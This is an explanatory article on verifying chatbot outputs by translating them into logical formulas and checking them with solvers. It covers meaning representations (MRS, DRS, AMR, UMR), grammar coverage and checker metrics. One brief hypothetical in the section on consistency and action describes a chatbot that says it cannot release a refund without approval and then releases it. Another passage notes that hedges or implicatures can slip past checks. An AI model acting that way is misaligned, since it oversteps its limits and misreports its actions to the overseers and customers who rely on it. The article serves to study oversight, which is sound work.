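# Translating language model outputs into formal meaning representations so that they can be checked

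## The proposal and what a check can establish

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently even when they are wrong. One proposal for overseeing them uses tools from formal logic. A translator converts what a model says or plans to do into a meaning representation, a formal structure, such as a logical formula, that states what a sentence means. A separate program then checks this representation against a specification, a set of rules that people have already written in the same formal language, and returns a verdict with a reason.

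The goal of translating language into formal representations is much older than chatbots. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues trace it from Aristotle's syllogisms through early AI programs to semantic parsing, the field that builds programs to map sentences to meaning representations. Language models now do much of this work, and researchers call it autoformalization. The word dates from 2018 and at first meant translating mathematics into the languages of proof-checking software.

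Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, already sells a check of this kind to companies that want to test a chatbot's answers against their own policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes the system and opens with an example of a mistake it should catch, in which an airline's chatbot wrongly states that a customer is eligible for a refund.

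### One refund, step by step

In an invented example, a shop's only rule is that refunds above £500 need a manager's approval. A customer tells the shop's chatbot that she has sent back an £800 camera and that no manager has approved the refund. She asks whether she will get her money, and the chatbot answers, "Yes, the full £800 will be in your account by Friday."

The shop put its rule into formal language long before this conversation. It reads:

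*if Amount > 500 and Paid, then Approved*

The translator turns the customer's report into two premises, *Amount = 800* and *not Approved*, and the chatbot's answer into the claim *Paid*. If the amount is 800 and *Paid* is true, the rule requires *Approved*, which contradicts the second premise. The verdict is therefore "contradicted", and the reason consists of the rule and the two premises, which together are inconsistent with the claim. The shop can block the answer, or send the reason back to the chatbot and ask for a better one.

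"By Friday" disappeared along the way. The shop's vocabulary has no symbol for a payment date, so the verdict does not cover that half of the promise. Small changes to the exchange give other verdicts:

| The customer reports | The chatbot answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| £800, no approval | "You will get the £800." | Contradicted |
| £800, no approval | "We can't pay this as things stand." | Follows |
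| £800, nothing about approval | "You will get the £800." | Consistent but not implied |
| £800, a manager approved | "You will get the £800." | Consistent but not implied |
| £800, no approval | "We value your custom." | No verdict |

The checker does not return "follows" in the fourth row because the rule makes approval necessary for payment but not sufficient, and the checker adds nothing to what the rule states. Anyone who works in the shop would assume that an approved refund gets paid, but the checker can use that assumption only if somebody writes it as a second rule: *if Amount > 500 and Approved, then Paid*.

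### Entailment, and how a solver finds it

*Paid* could be a bare yes-or-no symbol because the example had only one refund in it. To talk about many refunds at once, logicians use predicates, which have slots for things: *Paid(x)* for "the shop pays x", *Approved(m, x)* for "m approved x". The connecting words have fixed meanings. "A and B" is true when both parts are, and "not A" is true when A is false. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B false, so a £20 refund satisfies the shop's rule automatically. "Every" becomes ∀ and "some" becomes ∃. The full rule is then:

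∀x ((Refund(x) ∧ Amount(x) > 500 ∧ Paid(x)) → ∃m (Manager(m) ∧ Approved(m, x)))

For every refund x above £500 that the shop pays, there is some manager m who approved x. (Put the "some" in front of the "every" and the formula demands one single manager who approved them all.)

A conclusion follows from premises, or the premises *entail* it, when it is true in every situation in which they are true. Equivalently, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, no interpretation of the non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Renaming *Approved* as *Purple* throughout therefore leaves every verdict the same. The connection between the symbol and an actual manager's signature is outside the logic.

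There may be infinitely many possible situations, so nobody can check them one at a time. A solver can be used instead. It is a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. To find out whether a conclusion follows, one gives the solver the premises and the *negation* of the conclusion. If these cannot all be true together, the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are true, so it follows. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025), a beginner's tutorial, demonstrates this by asserting that all humans are mortal, that Socrates is human and that Socrates is *not* mortal. The solver returns "unsat", for unsatisfiable. In the shop, the answer "we can't pay this as things stand" can be checked the same way. One asserts the rule, *Amount = 800*, *not Approved*, and the negation of the answer, which is *Paid*. The result is unsat,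 so the answer follows.

Two such queries yield three of the verdicts. If the negated claim is unsatisfiable alongside the rules and premises, the claim follows. If the claim is unsatisfiable alongside them, they contradict it. If both queries are satisfiable, the claim is consistent but not implied, and the solver can produce one scenario in which the claim holds and another in which it fails. For the customer who never mentioned approval, the scenario in which the shop pays has to include a manager's approval, so the shop knows to ask her about it.

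Before the check, An and colleagues test whether the premises contradict the rules. The check needs this test because contradictory premises entail every conclusion. No situation makes such premises all true, so none makes them true while the conclusion is false. Without the test, if a customer wrote both that a manager had approved her refund and that no manager had, the check would return "follows" for any answer. Amazon's system returns "Impossible" instead.

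"No verdict" has several causes. In Amazon's system, the text may be too long, the translators may disagree, or nothing in the text may match the policy's vocabulary. The solver can also fail to reach an answer. Engineering cannot entirely prevent this, because Church and Turing each proved in 1936 that no program can decide entailment for all formulas containing "every" and "some". Solvers therefore have a third output, "unknown", which they also return when they run out of time or memory. A careful design distinguishes "unknown" from rejection. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026), a program that tests translations into logic, treats an unfinished search as an abstention, so reaching a time limit never counts as evidence of a bad translation.

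### The alternative: another model as judge

A simpler check is to give a second language model the policy and the answer and ask whether they are consistent. Many companies do this, and the models used as judges have become good. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, including the leading ones of spring 2026. On 350 pairs of answers in which one was objectively better, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the answer labeled better 96.4% of the time. GPT-4o, from 2024, did so 66.7% of the time.

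Repeating the same judgment does not expose the remaining errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts each time it saw the same material, but about 62% of its verdicts favored whichever answer was in one particular position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in its panel, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Using the votes of five copies of a small Qwen model instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

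A judge's explanation is also just more text. An and colleagues give an example from 2025 in which a park charges 50 dollars, or 75% of that in low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a 10-dollar processing fee. Visitors may buy credits for 60 cents each that count for a dollar, but using them caps the discount at 25%. Tax is 10%. A senior with 35.40 dollars asks whether she can get in during low season, and a chatbot tells her no. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both judged the answer correct, with plausible reasoning. Admission without credits costs 35.75 dollars, but the solver found that she could get in for 35.34 by buying 15 credits for 9 dollars and accepting the smaller discount. A reader can confirm that total by hand, without trusting the solver.

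When the verdict is "follows" or "contradicted", there is no single scenario to check, but some solvers can write out a step-by-step proof. Barrett and colleagues describe this proof as a certificate that others can use to validate the result independently. An auditor, a regulator or the customer's lawyer could check it with a different program, whereas a language model's opinion comes with no comparable certificate.

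But the certificate starts from the formulas, and a language model usually wrote those. Suppose the shop has adopted its second rule and the translator overlooks the word "no" in "no manager has approved". The premises now contain *Approved*, the claim *Paid* follows, and the shop receives a valid proof of a promise it should have blocked. Clark and Katz conclude that pairing a model with a solver moves the model's errors into the translation rather than removing them. The error can be as simple as failing to copy text. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), a solver-backed checker wrongly passed 23 outputs after GPT-4.1 altered the text instead of copying it into the checker.

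The solver is also not always the most accurate method. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, gave the same formulas to a solver and to the language model that had written them. The model's conclusions differed from the solver's, but for several of the models tested, having the model reason over the formulas was more accurate than any other method. A likely reason is that a model can fill in what an incomplete formula leaves out with what any reader would assume, as the shop's staff would in the fourth row of the table. This helps when the assumption is right, but it also means that the verdict no longer rests on the written rules alone.

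### Consistent, implied, true, acted on

Readers can easily take "verified" to mean more than a check has shown. The least it could mean is that the text is consistent, which requires only that it contradict neither itself nor the rules. This is a weak requirement, since even a promise of a free holiday with every camera is consistent with the refund rule.

Entailment is much stronger, but it depends on the rules and premises supplied. If the customer reports that a manager approved her refund, and the second rule is in force, then "you will get the £800" follows, even if she made the manager up. The solver can't check the shop's records unless somebody supplies them as premises, and it can't detect that the shop changed its policy last week. So a claim can follow from the rules and still be false. This can also happen when the policy lacks the necessary vocabulary. AWS's *Automated Reasoning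 checks concepts* gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the check may return "valid". The documentation advises customers to treat any untranslated part of a text as a warning.

Checking what a model writes does not establish what it will do next. A chatbot with access to the payment system might write, "I can't release this money until a manager approves it," which follows from the shop's rule, and then release the money. To cover the payment, a check has to examine the action itself, as in *interwhen* (2026), where programs generated from a written policy test an AI agent's steps while it works. Even then, the check can't stop an action unless something acts on its result. Amazon's checks only report their results, and the customer's own software has to do the blocking,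 according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*

### Measuring a checker

Suppose the shop tests its checker on 1,000 chatbot answers that people have already judged, 800 as good and 200 as bad. An answer is "approved" if the checker returns "follows", and "flagged" if it returns "contradicted" or "consistent but not implied".

| | Approved | Flagged | No verdict | Total |
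|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 148 | 322 | 330 | 800 |
| Bad answers | 12 | 118 | 70 | 200 |
| Total | 160 | 440 | 400 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of answers that got a verdict, 600 of 1,000, or 60%. Precision is the share of approvals that are right, 148 of 160, or 92.5%. Recall is the share of good answers that were approved, 148 of 800, or 18.5%. False approvals are 12 of all 1,000 decisions, or 1.2%.

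An and colleagues define soundness as 100% minus that last figure, which gives 98.8% in this case. They prefer it to precision because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one conversation is to end in a wrong approval. That is a reasonable measure for an operator, but someone who has received an approved answer needs precision, the share of approvals that are correct. Here, 12 of the 160 approvals are wrong, or about one in 13.

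The 98.8% figure also makes the checker look better than it is. A program that approved 160 answers at random would score 96.8%, even though about 32 of those answers would be bad. A program that approved nothing would score 100%, with zero recall and undefined precision. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall.

The rate of false approvals and the precision also depend on the share of bad answers. This checker passes 6% of bad answers (12 of 200) and 18.5% of good ones. If those two rates stay fixed and a better chatbot gives only 20 bad answers in 1,000, false approvals fall to about 0.1% of decisions and precision rises above 99%. With a worse chatbot, half of whose answers are bad, false approvals rise to 3% of decisions and about one approval in four is wrong. A benchmark figure therefore carries over to a real deployment only if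 the share of bad answers is similar, or if the report gives the two pass rates separately.

"Soundness" means different things in different papers. In logic, a proof system is sound if it never derives a conclusion that does not follow from the premises, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* explains, so soundness cannot be expressed as a percentage. In *interwhen*, it means that a generated checking program agrees with the written rule on every input. Neither kind of soundness measures how many wrong promises will reach a shop's customers.

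Most systems have a setting that trades off these measures. In Amazon's system, several language models translate each text independently, and the customer chooses how many must agree before the solver's verdict counts. Requiring more agreement removes some mistranslations but leaves more texts without a verdict. In the invented shop, a stricter setting might cut approvals from 160 to 90 and wrong approvals from 12 to 4. Precision would rise to 95.6% and recall would drop to under 11%. The number of good answers left unapproved, for a person to read or the chatbot to rewrite, would rise from 652 to 714.

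## What formal meaning representations record and leave out

The shop's rule needed only a handful of symbols, and whoever wrote the rule chose them in advance. Linguists have also built general-purpose notations, in which one could in principle write down the meaning of any sentence. Even short sentences give such a notation trouble. "Every student saw a teacher" has two meanings. Perhaps each student saw some teacher or other:

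∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Teacher(y) ∧ Saw(x, y)))

Or perhaps they all saw the same one:

∃y (Teacher(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Saw(x, y)))

The same-teacher formula entails the looser one, but not the other way round, so the safer choice depends on whether the sentence is a premise or a claim under test. Suppose a school requires that one teacher sees all the students before a coach leaves, and the checker takes as a premise a report that "every student saw a teacher". If the report had the looser meaning but the translator picks the same-teacher formula, the solver wrongly approves the departure. Picking the looser formula for a premise may prevent a deserved approval, but it cannot produce a false one. For a claim under test, the stronger formula is safer because the solver then has more to prove.

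### Minimal Recursion Semantics: one structure for both readings

A translator can also put off choosing the scope order of quantifiers such as "every" and "a". Minimal Recursion Semantics (MRS) is a notation that allows this, and the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar, produces its analyses in MRS. In *Minimal Recursion Semantics*, Copestake, Flickinger and colleagues (2005) had machine translation in mind, where the order usually makes no difference to the result. Manshadi, Allen and Swift (2012) report in *An Annotation Scheme for Quantifier Scope Disambiguation* that even human annotators have struggled to mark the order.

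MRS breaks a sentence into elementary predications, each a single relation with its arguments, and usually one per word. Each carries a label, called a handle. In slightly simplified form, the student sentence becomes:

- h1: every(x, h2, h3)
- h2: student(x)
- h4: a(y, h5, h6)
- h5: teacher(y)
- h7: see(x, y)

"Every" has two slots. The first is for what it ranges over, and h2 fills it with "student". The second, h3, is for what is true of every student. Nothing in the list has the label h3, so that slot is empty. The second slot of "a", h6, is empty for the same reason.

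A later step fills the empty slots. Every slot needs a filler, no predication may fill two slots, and the result must form a single tree. Only two solutions satisfy these conditions. Setting h3 = h4 and h6 = h7 puts "a" inside "every", which gives the reading where the students may have seen different teachers. Setting h6 = h1 and h3 = h7 puts "every" inside "a", which gives the reading where all the students saw the same teacher.

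Longer sentences also need explicit constraints. In "Every nephew of some famous politician runs", free linking would also allow the reading that everyone who runs is some famous politician's nephew. Copestake and colleagues rule this out with a constraint they call *qeq*, for "equality modulo quantifiers". It ties a slot to a particular label and allows only quantifiers between them. Here it keeps "nephew" in the slot for what "every" ranges over, while "some famous politician" can still go inside or outside that slot.

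A solver can't work with empty slots, so a checker has to fill them eventually. It could guess the most likely reading from context, or test every reading and approve the output only if all of them pass. Testing every reading is safer but multiplies the work. Even "Every dog probably chases some white cat" has six readings, because "probably" can take several positions relative to the two quantifiers.

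### A negation and two pronouns

MRS represents each sentence separately. For the text "A student saw a teacher. He did not see her," it therefore does not record that "he" refers to the teacher and "her" to the student.

Discourse Representation Structures, or DRSs, are a notation for whole texts. Each is a box with two parts, a list of the things under discussion and a list of conditions on them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* explains, a construction procedure extends the existing structure whenever a new sentence comes in. After both sentences the box contains:

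[x, y | student(x), teacher(y), saw(x, y), not [ | saw(y, x)]]

The box contains no pronouns because the program that built it matched them with x and y. The negation has its own inner box, which shows exactly what is negated. Inner boxes also limit what later pronouns can refer to. After "No manager approved the refund", the variable for the manager exists only inside the negated box, so a following "she" has to refer to someone else.

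Abstract Meaning Representation, or AMR, is simpler and much more widely used. Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2013), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking*, wanted a format in which annotators could write out the meanings of thousands of English sentences quickly. An AMR is a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose edges are the relations between them. "He did not see her" becomes:

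```
(s / see-01
   :polarity -
   :ARG0 (h / he)
   :ARG1 (s2 / she))
```

The label "see-01" refers to a numbered sense of the verb in PropBank, a dictionary of verb senses and their roles. ARG0 is the one who sees, and ARG1 is the one seen. AMR represents each sentence separately, so it does not record who "he" and "she" are.

Negation is a more serious problem. Banarescu and colleagues give a logical version of AMR in which a graph is a series of statements joined by "and". If some statements are dropped from such a series, the rest still follow. Bos (2019), in *Separating Argument Structure from Logical Structure in AMR*, points out that "Mary did not leave" then entails "Mary left", because the minus sign that marks negation is one of the statements that can be dropped. AMR graphs also misrepresent "every". Read literally, the graph for "every snake bit itself" means that every snake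 bit every snake.

Bos's repair adds a second layer to the graph that marks which parts are inside a negation or a conditional. The repaired graphs match the DRSs in the Parallel Meaning Bank, an annotated collection of texts. People still use AMR as an intermediate step in translating text into logic. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) parses arguments into AMR and then applies a conversion algorithm by Bos. It notes that the results depend on the distinctions AMR makes.

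The graphs do preserve some useful distinctions. A policy checker would need to tell "the boy need not go" from "the boy must not go", and these get different graphs because the minus sign attaches to the obligation in the first and to the going in the second. But Banarescu and colleagues left out tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural, partly to speed up annotation. The graphs also don't distinguish real events from imagined ones. In the graph for "the boy wants to go", the going has the same status as the wanting, so a program that reads the graph as a list of facts would conclude that he went. Mansouri (2025), in *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation*, adds that "Only John ate the apple" and "John only ate the apple" share a graph, although only the first means that nobody else ate it.

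### What Uniform Meaning Representation adds

Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR) is an attempt to restore much of this while keeping AMR's simplicity. In *Designing a Uniform Meaning Representation for Natural Language Processing*, Van Gysel, Vigus and colleagues add an optional node that records scope. For "Someone didn't answer all the questions", the node puts "someone" first, so the formula means that a person left at least one question unanswered. If the order were reversed, the sentence would be about questions that nobody answered.

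A second graph covers the whole document. It links pronouns to the people they stand for, places events in time relative to one another, and records who affirms or denies each event and how firmly. *Building a Broad Infrastructure for Uniform Meaning Representations* (Bonn, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news story about a man named Edmund Pope, which includes the sentence "He denied any wrongdoing." The graph identifies "he" as Pope. It marks the denial as affirmed by the story's writer and the wrongdoing as denied by Pope. The shop could use the same distinction to separate "a manager approved it" from "the customer says a manager approved it".

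| | MRS | DRS | AMR | UMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Left open; possible orders recoverable | Fixed by nested boxes | Missing | Optional scope node |
| Tense and time | Tense, where the grammar shows it | Conditions on times | Missing | Links between events and times |
| Modality ("may", "must") | Predicates that take scope | Operators on boxes | Ordinary concepts | Graded strength, with a source |
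| Reference across sentences | Missing | Included | Missing from the basic format | Included |
| Word sense | Only where grammar distinguishes it | WordNet senses in the main collections | PropBank senses | PropBank-style senses, where a dictionary exists |

UMR remains a research project. Bonn and colleagues describe a first release of about 2,200 sentence graphs in six languages, 209 of them in English. *SETUP* (Markle, Gutierrez Bach and Wein, 2025) reports 210,237 graphs in version 2.0, but 175,268 of them are Czech. Many of the 29,912 English graphs come from sessions of the video game Minecraft and represent sentences such as "Builder picks up a purple block". Version 2.1, which Štěpánek, Lopatková and colleagues published in 2025 as *Uniform Meaning Representation 2.1 (Czech and Latin)*, contains no English.

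Markle and colleagues' English parser scores well against human-made graphs, but it handles only single sentences, so it leaves out the document graph, where a checker would find who vouched for each claim. Researchers were still working on the foundations in March 2026. *Enhancing Structured Meaning Representations with Aspect Classification* (2026) adds labels for whether events are complete or ongoing, as a step towards full UMR graphs. *Word Alignment-Based Evaluation of Uniform Meaning Representations* (2026) addresses the more basic problem of how to score one graph against another.

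### Languages built for a task

Engineers who check software and plans mostly use none of these notations. They use small formal languages in which the author of a specification first lists the available symbols. SMT-LIB, the standard input language for one large family of solvers, works this way. The refund case from the previous section looks like this:

```
(declare-const Amount Real)
(declare-const Paid Bool)
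(declare-const Approved Bool)
(assert (=> (and (> Amount 500) Paid) Approved))
(assert (= Amount 800))
(assert (not Approved))
(assert Paid)
(check-sat)
```

The first three lines declare a number and two yes-or-no symbols. The fourth is the shop's rule, and the next three are the two premises and the chatbot's claim. The solver returns "unsat", so the verdict is again "contradicted". If a translator used an undeclared symbol such as *Friday*, the solver would return an error.

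That rule doesn't specify order, so it is still true if a manager signs the form a week after the shop pays the refund. Temporal logic describes sequences of steps and has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". The shop could write *(not Paid) until Approved*, which forbids payment at every step before the approval. In the standard version, "A until B" also requires B to happen at some point, so a refund that no manager ever approves violates the formula even if the shop never pays it. Logicians use "weak until" when B may never happen. Neither operator measures time in days, so "within five days" needs an extended logic.

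Planning languages, of which PDDL is the best known, describe actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. The shop might define *pay-refund* with the precondition *Approved* and the effect *Paid*. A program can check a proposed plan one action at a time, updating the facts after each and stopping at the first action whose preconditions fail. A plan cannot include offering store credit unless someone has defined an action for it.

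In all three languages, a well-formed statement is ready to check immediately because it uses the same symbols as the rules, but nobody can state anything the designers left out. AMR and MRS can represent the words of almost any sentence, but their symbols come from English rather than the shop's policy, so their statements aren't immediately ready to check against it.

### From a correct graph to a policy variable

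Suppose the chatbot writes, "We've sent £800 to your card." A parser returns a graph that no linguist would fault:

```
(s / send-01
   :ARG0 (w / we)
   :ARG1 (m / monetary-quantity
            :quant 800
            :unit (p / pound))
   :ARG2 (c / card
            :poss (y / you)))
```

The shop's rule contains *Amount*, *Paid* and *Approved*. None of these appears in the graph, so the solver finds the sentence consistent with the rule, as it would any unrelated sentence. Someone has to add a statement that connects the graph to the rule, such as *if we send money to the customer's card, then Paid is true and Amount is the sum sent*.

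This mapping rule can let through refunds that break the policy. If the chatbot writes that it has sent £400 and then another £400, both graphs are correct, and each mapped amount is below the £500 limit. The check therefore passes an £800 refund that no manager approved. The error is in the mapping, not the parser or the solver, because the policy's *Amount* meant the total refunded for the purchase and the mapping treated it as the size of one payment.

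The shop would also need many such rules. AMR merges grammatical variants of the same word more reliably than different words for the same thing. It gives "he described her as a genius" and "his description of her: genius" the same graph, but Mansouri notes that "he was absent" and "he was not present" get different graphs, and Banarescu and colleagues say that AMR does not unify "US" with "United States". "We've credited your account" and "the money is on its way" would each need their own rule to map them to *Paid*. The customer's side has the same problem. Whether "the duty manager signed it off" counts as *Approved* depends on whom the shop regards as a manager, which can't be determined from grammar.

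A language model can skip the general representation and translate the sentence directly into *Paid*, just as the translators in Amazon's system translate text directly into a policy's variables. This handles far more wordings than a list of hand-written rules. But the step from "sent to your card" to *Paid* then happens inside the model, where an auditor can't read it and check it for gaps as they could with a written mapping rule.

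### Hedges, implicature and vagueness

Some content is hard to capture in any of these formats. If the chatbot writes "You should get the £800", UMR can mark the payment as probable and name the chatbot as the source. It can also nest these marks, as in "The senator probably thinks that the bill could pass tomorrow", where the writer is fairly sure of the senator's belief and the senator considers the bill's passing only possible. But the shop's *Paid* is either true or false, so the mapping can't preserve the hedge. If it treats the hedged sentence as true, the check takes a cautious forecast for a firm promise. If it ignores hedged sentences, a chatbot can get around the rule by adding "probably".

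The other formats represent hedges less fully. In MRS, "probably" is a predicate with a position in the tree, and a solver can't infer anything from it until someone writes rules for it. AMR gives the same graph to "the boy doesn't think the team will win" and "the boy thinks the team won't win". It would likewise represent a customer who writes "I don't think a manager approved it" as believing that no manager did, when the customer may simply not know.

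An implicature is something a listener infers from a speaker's choice to say something, beyond what the words state. Asked whether a refund will come through, the chatbot might reply, "Our manager approves nearly all of these." Most customers would take this as a yes. A faithful formula contains only the generalization about the manager, which breaks no rule, so the misleading reply passes the check. *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026), which uses language models to repair faulty AMR graphs, instructs the model to include implicatures "only if explicitly expressed". Leaving out unstated implicatures is right because a speaker can cancel them without contradiction. For example, "Some of the refunds went through" suggests that others did not, but the speaker can add "in fact, all of them did". If the translator had recorded the suggestion as part of the meaning,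 the solver would report a contradiction where there is none.

A formula can translate a vague word correctly and still give the solver nothing to test. "We'll pay you promptly" becomes a payment with the property *prompt*, but no logic specifies when a payment stops being prompt. Somebody has to choose a number before the promise can be compared with a rule. If the shop chooses five days, payments made a minute before and a minute after that limit are classified differently, based on a sharp cutoff that the chatbot's sentence did not contain.

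## How hand-written grammars work and how much text they cover

Linguists, mainly at Stanford University, began writing the English Resource Grammar (ERG) by hand in the early 1990s, and its developers still maintain it. It produces analyses in MRS and covers more text than any other formal grammar. *The DELPH-IN Grammary* (Bond and Flickinger, 2026) lists it among 23 related grammars for 17 languages, of which only the English, German, Japanese, Norwegian and Spanish ones are mature and have broad coverage.

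The ERG is a precision grammar, meant to accept only grammatical English sentences and give each one its meaning. Its developers report coverage of about 94% for recent releases. But most coverage figures include every sentence that gets an analysis, even a wrong one, and a checker needs the right one.

### From a sentence to an MRS

To analyze "A manager approved the refund", the parser first looks up each word in the grammar's lexicon. Flickinger (2024) reports in *Implementing a theory at scale* that the lexicon has 45,000 entries. Each entry belongs to one of about 1,400 types, which specify how a word can be used. "Manager" is a countable noun, so its singular form needs a word such as "a" or "the" before it. "Approved" needs a subject and can take an object.

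About 300 constructions specify how words and phrases combine, such as a verb with its object or a noun with its article. Every combination uses unification, which merges two descriptions into one and fails if they conflict. "A" requires a singular noun and "managers" is plural, so they do not unify and cannot form the phrase "a managers".

Unification also builds the meaning. In simplified form, the entry for "approved" includes a predication, *approve(x, y)*, whose variables do not yet stand for anything. When the verb combines with "the refund", y becomes the refund's variable, and when the result combines with "a manager", x becomes the manager's. The parser completes the MRS as it finishes parsing the sentence. "The refund was approved by a manager" yields the same predication with the same arguments, so one mapping rule to the shop's *Approved* would cover both wordings.

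The parser tries every combination that the rules permit. "We refunded the customer with a voucher" has two analyses, because the voucher may be the means of payment or something the customer had. Ordinary sentences often have dozens of analyses, not counting the scope orders that a single MRS leaves open. The parser stores all the analyses in a packed forest, which holds only one copy of any part that several analyses share.

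A statistical model then ranks the analyses. It is trained on the Redwoods treebank, which contained about 114,000 sentences by 2024. Annotators build the treebank by picking the right analysis from the grammar's candidates. A checker would normally use the top-ranked analysis.

### Why returning nothing can be useful

If no combination of rules covers the whole sentence, the parser returns nothing. Looser parsers return something more often, but Kakkonen and Sutinen, in *Coverage-based Evaluation of Parser Generalizability*, explain that loosening a grammar's constraints lets in wrong analyses, while adding constraints makes it reject some acceptable sentences. In 2008 they ran five other parsers on 826,485 sentences. One of them, the Apple Pie Parser, covered 98.5% of the sentences, but its published accuracy score was more than ten points below the next-lowest score.

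Some parsers trained on annotated text always return an analysis. In *From Dependency to Compositionality*, Pareschi (2026) ran one of them on 2,922 sentences written by four recent language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it analyzed every one. Pareschi did not measure whether the analyses were correct. When he cut off 500 of the sentences after each successive word, the parser treated 77% of the fragments as complete statements. If a chatbot's answer broke off at "We will refund you only if the", a parser like this could still pass a statement to the checker, whereas a precision grammar should find no analysis of the whole string.

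When a grammar produces no analysis for a sentence, a checker can send the sentence to a person, but it has no such warning when an analysis is wrong. A strict grammar is therefore useful even to systems that rely on language models for translation, such as FOL-Proof, which uses the ERG as a cross-check.

The grammar's writers decide how strict to make it, and they sometimes make it less strict so that it covers more text. English permits "systems analyst" but not "flowers garden". According to *Measuring Implemented Grammar Evolution* (Flickinger, 2018), the 2014 version of the ERG had no general rule for compounds that begin with a plural noun, so its writers tried to list the common ones individually. The 2018 version has general rules that 1,055 sentences in the treebank use, but these rules also accept "flowers garden".

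### From 15% to 94%

The first test on a broad range of text showed low coverage. *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus* (Baldwin, Bender and colleagues, 2004) tested the grammar on 20,000 random strings from the written part of the corpus. The grammar then had only about 10,500 lexical entries, and its developers had worked mostly with conversations about appointments and emails about online shopping.

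The grammar could not handle unknown words other than names and numbers, so Baldwin and colleagues set aside every string that contained one, which left 32% of the sample. The parser found at least one analysis for 57% of those strings, and 83% of the parsed strings had a correct analysis among the candidates. Multiplying the three figures gives the share of the original sample that received a correct analysis, about 15%, or some 3,000 strings.

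Baldwin and colleagues also worked out why the other 43% of the known-word strings had failed. For each string, they guessed at a cause, reworded the string slightly to remove it, and tested whether the grammar could then parse it correctly. Gaps in the lexicon accounted for 40% of the failures. Usually the lexicon listed the word but not in the role needed, such as "table" as a noun but not as a verb. Constructions missing from the grammar accounted for 39%. Preprocessing errors, unusual fragments such as "Small world", and searches that exceeded the parser's resource limits made up about 4% each. The remaining 11% were ungrammatical strings or lists of names and numbers, which a precision grammar can reasonably leave unparsed.

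The vocabulary was the easiest part to improve. By 2010 the lexicon had 35,000 entries, and the parser could give an unknown word a generic entry based on its likely part of speech. In *WikiWoods*, Flickinger, Oepen and Ytrestøl ran this version on just over half a million sentences and headings from Wikipedia, and it produced an analysis for just under 85% of them.

They then drew 1,000 of the parsed items at random and had the grammar's main developer judge the top-ranked analysis of each. Leaving out a few items with typing or segmentation errors, he found 657 correct, 181 nearly correct and 147 incorrect. The results were much worse for longer sentences:

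| Length in words | Correct | Nearly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 5–14 | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| 15–24 | 50% | 29% | 20% |
| 25 or more | 32% | 34% | 34% |
| All | 67% | 18% | 15% |

Since 85% of items got an analysis and two-thirds of the top-ranked analyses were correct, a program that always used the top-ranked analysis would have been fully correct on about 57% of the items.

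The "nearly correct" analyses typically attached a phrase to the wrong word or incorrectly grouped the items joined by "and". Flickinger and colleagues judged that these errors did not materially change the meaning, but a policy check may need a higher standard. Suppose a shop's policy is "Managers approve refunds above £500 in writing." If the parser attaches "in writing" to "refunds" instead of "approve", the formula no longer requires written approval.

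### Finding the right analysis and ranking it first

The top-ranked analysis can be wrong either because the grammar produces no correct analysis or because the statistical model ranks a correct one too low. Verified coverage distinguishes the two cases by measuring the share of inputs for which a human judge finds a correct analysis among those returned. In the 100 Wikipedia articles that annotators checked by hand for WikiWoods, the parser returned at least one analysis for 88% of items. For a little over 9% of all items, the annotator rejected every candidate, so better ranking could not have helped. Verified coverage was therefore just under 80%.

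Ranking remains a large source of error. In *Scoring Both Directions*, Dan (2026) tested the 2014 version of the grammar on 998 newswire sentences for which annotators had already chosen the right analysis. The top-ranked analysis matched theirs exactly on 50.5% of the sentences, even though the ranking model's training data included these texts. Most of the mismatches were small, since the analyses scored 91 out of 100 when Dan compared them piece by piece. But a checker that used only the top-ranked analysis would have had at least a small error in about half of its formulas. When Claude Opus 5 was shown three examples and asked to write the MRS instead, it matched the annotators exactly on only 1.4% of the sentences.

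### What kind of text, and who has worked on it

Coverage varies with the type of text. Flickinger's 2018 comparison gives figures for eight collections in the treebank:

| Text | Average words | Parsed, 2014 version | Verified, 2014 version | Verified, 2018 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer emails | 9 | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| Sentences for learners of English | 12 | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Norwegian tourism brochures | 14 | 98% | 92% | 96% |
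| Scheduling and hotel dialogues | 7 | 96% | 92% | 93% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 21 | 96% | 88% | 93% |
| Brown corpus (mixed prose) | 18 | 94% | 83% | 91% |
| Wikipedia | 18 | 92% | 80% | 89% |
| Essay on open-source software | 22 | 92% | 79% | 93% |

The high figure for customer emails is encouraging for something like the shop's chatbot, although those emails average only nine words per sentence. The 2018 gains may look slightly larger than they were because annotators had switched to a tool that showed them every analysis instead of the top 500, though Flickinger considers this effect minor.

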